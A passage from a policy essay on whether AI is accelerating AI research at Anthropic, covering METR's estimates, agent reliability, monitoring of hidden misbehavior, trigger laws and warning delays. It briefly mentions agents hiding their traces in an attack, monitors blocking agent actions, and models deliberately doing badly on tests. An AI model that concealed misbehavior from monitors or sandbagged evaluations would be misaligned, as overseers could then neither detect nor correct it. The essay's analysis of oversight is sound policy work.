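| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times | Not given |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one.

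There are good reasons to treat these figures cautiously. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

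Estimates based on individual productivity are weaker still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up the whole company equally, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

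Public data are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The Institute for Progress says Epoch's benchmarks showed no further speedup as of August. This may be partly because METR could include unreleased Anthropic models.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is uncertain and it may not extend to other companies. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would take over AI research gradually, since employees mostly use the models as assistants. But it weakens any reassurance from the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, because AI can apparently speed up research considerably before it can do open-ended research alone.

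### Reliability and hidden misbehavior

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep people in charge partly because AI is unreliable. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say AI's capabilities are doubling every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity. A model that succeeds half the time can help a researcher who checks the results, but it is useless for running a power grid unattended.

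Small error rates matter a great deal on long tasks. If a job has 40 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job correctly only 67% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 96% of the time. A government should therefore track whether agents reach high success rates on long, unfamiliar tasks, because organizations will be tempted to withdraw supervision when those rates rise.

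Hidden misbehavior is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in AI as Normal Technology that the agents in the July attack hid their traces badly. A government would want to know if later agents did it better. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked over 20,000 agent actions in August, about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

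A fall in these numbers could mean that agents were misbehaving less or hiding it better. Outside testers could tell which by planting examples of misbehavior, some of them disguised, and counting how many the monitors missed.

### A procedure with example triggers

The triggers and responses below are illustrations. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor their critics have proposed these levels.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | Example trigger | Response |
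|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in high-risk work | Sector regulator | A tenth of hospitals use a kind of tool that the regulator has never reviewed | Require local testing and begin an urgent review |
| Cyber offense and defense | National cybersecurity agency | Attackers exploit new patches before half of hospitals install them | Fund automatic updates and give defenders early access to new models |
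| Pace of AI research | CAISI and outside evaluators | The low end of the estimated range exceeds twice the old pace | Send in inspectors and shift computing power to safety work |
| Reliability on long tasks | Outside evaluators | Agents complete 99% of unfamiliar week-long tasks | Update oversight rules before organizations delegate critical work |
| Hidden misbehavior | Outside evaluators | Monitors miss more than 5% of planted cases | Suspend agents' network access until monitoring improves |

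The law would have to specify which estimate to use as well as the threshold. If the threshold were twice the old pace, Anthropic's index would trigger a response in October 2026 only if the rule used the high end of the range, 2.8, rather than the central estimate of 1.9 or the low end of 1.5. Using the low end avoids false alarms but delays action, so it suits a burdensome response such as moving computing power. Inspections are less burdensome and easy to reverse, so they could begin when the central estimate reached 1.5.

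Triggers of this kind can meet Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary interventions. The responses for AI companies are precautionary, but their burden falls on the developer that creates the risk, and a legislature would have approved these responses in advance.

### Preparing without settling the dispute

The Institute for Progress offers 23 recommendations that a government could adopt before anyone knows how far AI will automate research. It wants measures that target serious, irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI. The measures should also be worthwhile if the risks prove small, avoid penalizing cautious companies and countries, and be hard for officials to misuse. These criteria are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness principle. The right-hand column below compares the recommendations with the pair's published positions.

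| Area | Recommendations | Fit with the normal-technology program |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1–2 | Strong |
| Government capacity | 3–5 | Strong on technical staff, with no clear position on spying |
| Guidelines for rapid progress | 6 | Good, if evidence supports the thresholds |
| Verification technology | 7–12 | Good on research, doubtful on monitoring foreign computing |
| Resilience | 13–14 | Strong |
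| Extending the US lead | 15–21 | Mixed |
| International cooperation | 22–23 | Good |

The recommendations on government capacity include an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, which would place staff inside frontier companies. CAISI would advise the agencies that handle disease, cybersecurity and finance without replacing them, so the plan fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several regulators.

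The think tank also uses "pacing" to mean something narrower than a general slowdown. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move researchers and computing power into safety work or useful products. The think tank isn't asking for this now, and it thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today. It wants a plan partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they want AI to spread and already support organizational standards as a way to pace development.

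Narayanan and Kapoor tolerate the existing export controls on chips but would probably object to tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Other measures meant to extend the American lead fit their program better. Protecting model weights from theft would prevent one of the shocks they worry about, and more electricity would help AI spread.

The case for research on verification is more evenly balanced. Fist and colleagues say that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology to check how others use AI chips. They warn that without this technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. Research would keep open an option less drastic than a pause, but the finished tools could also support the permanent monitoring of computing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

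The think tank's plan is weak on the most important indicator, automated research. The think tank wants companies to publish data on it but opposes a legal requirement to do so, limiting mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the principles that models are trained to follow. A company could therefore withhold the figures needed to decide whether it had crossed a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's program accepts mandatory transparency, so it could require companies to publish these figures.

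Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Confidential reports to CAISI would largely address that objection while letting officials check the evidence.

### Whether the warning would come in time

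Anthropic's experience suggests that a warning can come before a catastrophe but after the threshold it was meant to signal has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If the pace of progress had doubled, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate.

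While METR worked, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold too, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

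Companies' own assessments are not a reliable source of warning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the small sample and vague questions in the company's staff survey. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

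Future warnings could leave less time to respond. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its understanding had changed several times during the study. Giving evaluators continuous access would save months compared with starting a separate investigation each time. Even this access could not guarantee enough time if AI began to improve itself much faster, or if models learned to deliberately do badly on tests.

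Congress would struggle to respond within four months. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025, and the Institute for Progress still listed it as pending more than a year later. A legislature therefore has to agree on triggers and responses before it needs them. It could pass a law that names the indicator, lets an agency certify that a company has crossed the threshold, and limits what the agency may then require.

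A trigger law could let officials act as quickly as they did against Claude Fable 5, but under published criteria. It would still create a standing power that officials might abuse, so the law should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.
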